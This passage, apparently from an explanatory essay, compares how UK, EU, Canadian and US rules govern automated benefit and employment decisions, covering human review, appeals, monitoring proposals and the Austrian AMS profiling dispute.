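Careful review takes the second office outside the UK's special restrictions and the EU's Article 22, but not outside the Canadian directive. Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV may still be easier to satisfy on paper, because the first caseworker formally makes that decision and the 2023 text doesn't test whether her involvement was meaningful. British law does include that test, which is the better way to assess her role, but the Canadian directive covers the tool whether or not her involvement was meaningful.

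In all four systems, the warehouse worker could normally appeal the refusal of a benefit under ordinary rules. An appeal body that sees the hospital letter can award the money without deciding whether the model or the caseworker refused the claim. The special rules matter more for people who don't appeal, because duties to test and monitor the model may expose a mistake that affects all of them.

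### Too weak, or too strict?

AIGS Canada, an AI safety group, thinks the Canadian rules are too weak. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use. It compares these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. Such safeguards would be excessive for parking permits. But it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that a benefits model works before it affects thousands of claims, and a questionnaire that departments fill in themselves is a poor substitute.

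The Federation of American Scientists warns that US agencies may end up with fragmented rules that protect people unevenly. FedScoop's findings partly support this, since agencies published very different amounts of information and some reclassified their tools around the deadline. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that OMB's guidance didn't fully address privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

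Another weakness of rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions is that they give a department a legal reason to add an official to the process even if she catches few mistakes. A department that fully automates its decisions has to find an exception under Article 22, even if it audits them and offers quick appeals, while one with a hurried reviewer may avoid Article 22 until somebody proves that she approves decisions without properly considering them. The SCHUFA ruling and the British test reduce this advantage, but only if a regulator or court sees how the officials work. Published review times and audits of the reviews would help a claimant more than a statement that a human was involved.

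The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, makes the opposite complaint and regards the case as a sign of hostility to technology. The data protection authority's decision also barred AMS from storing the data, so the agency had to delete everything it had developed, which Kopf valued at about €2.5 million. AMS won five years later, but by then the project was over. The agency says it would probably use AI today instead of the old statistical method.

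The loss was real, but Article 22 would have allowed the tool if the Austrian parliament had authorised it with proper safeguards. It is reasonable to expect a legislature to debate a system that uses gender and care responsibilities to decide who gets less help finding work. Kopf has a stronger case against the deletion and the five-year wait. Banning use of the tool while the courts considered the case would have protected jobseekers just as well, and AMS could still have launched the tool if it won.
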